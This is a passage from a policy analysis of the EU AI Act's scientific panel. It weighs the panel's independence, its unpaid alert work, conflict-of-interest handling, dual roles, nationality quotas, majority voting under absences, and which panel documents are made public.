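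| Fees | Pays for tasks the AI Office has requested | None |
| Starting and issuing an alert | None | Members start one and a majority issues it |

The panel's most obvious weakness is that members are not paid for preparing alerts on their own initiative. If three members spend ten days each on an alert and the other 57 each spend two hours reading it, the panel has worked about 44 working days unpaid. The Commission does reimburse travel for panel activities, within its budget.

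Because members prepare these alerts unpaid, nobody can accuse them of raising alarms to earn fees. But the lack of pay favours members whose employers let them spend two weeks on the work. The AI Office could solve this problem by requesting the work and paying for it, though it is unlikely to do so for an alert about a danger it has neglected.

The Secretariat's control over conflicts of interest is less obvious but may matter more. Article 68(4) of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the AI Office to set up systems to manage and prevent conflicts, since the members can hardly judge each other. But an abstention counts against an alert, so an alert becomes harder to adopt each time the Office excludes a member from the vote. This could happen even if the official responsible is honest and just being cautious. It would be safer to leave such decisions to staff at the Joint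 Research Centre who don't supervise model providers.

The Commission's power to dismiss members is narrower. Under the Regulation, it may dismiss an expert who resigns, loses the required independence or breaches confidentiality. It may not dismiss one for supporting an alert it finds inconvenient. The call for experts adds a vaguer ground, that a member is "no longer capable of contributing effectively". This ground isn't in the Regulation, so a member dismissed on that basis would have a good argument against the dismissal.

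### Can a member also advise the AI Office?

Alessandro Abate appears to be both a panel member and the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, still lists him as a member. Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI* describes the panel member as a professor of Verification and Control at Oxford, and the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* gives the adviser the same title, so they are the same person.

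It is less certain that he holds both positions at once. The university's notice is undated and doesn't mention the panel, and the Commission may have been slow to update its list.

The European Commission's *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) advertised the adviser's job as a post for a temporary agent, a member of the Commission's staff on a fixed-term contract. The adviser leads the AI Office's scientific approach to general-purpose AI and concentrates on testing and evaluation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024). The Office took a long time to fill the post. It was still looking in May 2025, despite "dozens of applications" (Kroet, 2025).

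Article 10 doesn't forbid panel members from also working for the Commission, because it covers only their ties to providers. A member who did both might vote on an alert and then help the AI Office assess it. But panel members may not take instructions, and a Commission employee normally has a superior, so the member would have to keep the two roles strictly apart.

Nothing suggests that Abate has done anything improper, and one vote in 60 will rarely decide the result. The bigger difficulty is that members who think the AI Office has been too slow may speak less freely in the panel's private discussions if one of the Office's senior advisers is present. If he does hold both posts, the simplest solution is for him to leave the panel. The Commission has a reserve list of qualified candidates to replace him, and until it filled the seat, an alert would need 30 votes instead of 31. Staying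 and abstaining from votes on alerts would be worse, because an abstention has the same effect as a vote against the alert.

### Terms, nationalities and the choice of chair

The best reply to these worries is that members have other careers. They serve in a personal capacity for two years, and a professor who loses a part-time seat on the panel still has a salary. Members who want another term have some reason to please the Commission, which decides on renewals, but a short term also limits what they have to lose. A longer, non-renewable term would remove that incentive, though fewer busy researchers might accept it.

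Nationality limits protect the panel from governments more than from the European Commission or the companies. The Commission's rules reserve at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Nationals of these countries hold 49 of the 60 seats on the published list, one more than the minimum. Each of the 27 Member States has at least one national on the panel, and seven have the maximum of three. Zenner says the Member States insisted on the quotas and could do so because the Regulation needed their approval.

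The nationality limits don't prevent members from coming from the same institution. Three members, including the chair, belong to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, and two more used to. All five have different nationalities. Key4biz reported that only one of the three Italian members lives and works in Italy. None of this makes the members less independent of the Commission or the companies, but colleagues with similar training may overlook the same things.

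The members' choice of chair is a more useful safeguard. They nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The Regulation doesn't oblige the Commission to appoint the people the panel recommends, but rejecting a majority's choice would be awkward. However, the chair can't appoint a rapporteur or veto the one the Commission chooses, so even a very independent chair depends on the Commission's cooperation.

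### Too few alerts, or weak ones

A panel that isn't independent could fail to issue a warranted alert or issue one with little evidence. Ties to a company could cause either error, depending on whether the model belongs to that company or a competitor. Closeness to the Commission seems more likely to discourage alerts, since an alert can embarrass an office that has missed a danger. But officials who already want to evaluate a model might encourage the panel to issue an alert, because it would make the evaluation easier to justify.

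The majority rule makes both errors harder to commit on purpose, because a few members with a shared interest can't issue an alert alone or block one that most of the panel supports. Its effect on honest mistakes depends on how many members vote. Suppose each voter independently has a 60% chance of supporting a sound alert and a 30% chance of supporting a weak one.

| Members voting | Votes needed | Chance that a sound alert passes | Chance that a weak alert passes |
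| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 31 | about 93% | about 0.04% |
| 45 | 31 | about 14% | almost zero |
| 45 | 23, if only the votes cast counted | about 91% | about 0.2% |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how absences affect the rule. It works very well when everyone votes. When 15 members are absent, it stops most sound alerts and gives almost no extra protection against weak ones, because a majority of the votes cast would nearly always have stopped those anyway. The panel can't change the rule, but it can vote online and give members enough time to reply.

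The calculation overstates the panel's reliability because experts don't decide independently. If they all rely on the same faulty test, 31 votes are little more reliable than one. Having a second team repeat the test would protect against this better than requiring a larger majority.

A weak alert probably also does less harm than a missed one. The AI Office can close a weak alert within two weeks, and the company may never hear of it. If the panel misses an alert, the Office has to discover the danger without its warning. Weak alerts would do more harm if the panel sent so many that officials stopped taking them seriously, but that risk is remote while the panel has published none.

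### What the public can check

Article 12 of the European Commission's rules requires the Secretariat to publish:

- the members' names, CVs and declarations of interests, confidentiality and commitment;
- the panel's rules of procedure;
- opinions or recommendations, unless this would disclose confidential or strategic information;
- who took part in hearings, and the conclusions.

Qualified alerts are not on the list. They might still count as opinions, but the European Commission's call, which isn't law, suggests that its drafters thought of them as something different. Its provisions on rapporteurs and hearings name recommendations, opinions and qualified alerts separately, while those on publication name only opinions and recommendations. Article 12 probably doesn't require alerts to be published, but it doesn't forbid it.

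An outsider could still ask for one under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents. The Commission could refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation, but it would normally have to give reasons. The Secretariat could also publish the number of alerts received and closed each year without revealing secrets about any model.

The public declarations have limits too. The Commission asks search engines not to show them and promises to keep each one online only while the member serves. More importantly, Article 12 doesn't require the Secretariat to publish which members wrote an opinion, how anyone voted or who stepped aside because of a conflict. A reader can learn that a member's employer received money from a company, but not whether that member then took part in the panel's work on the company's model.
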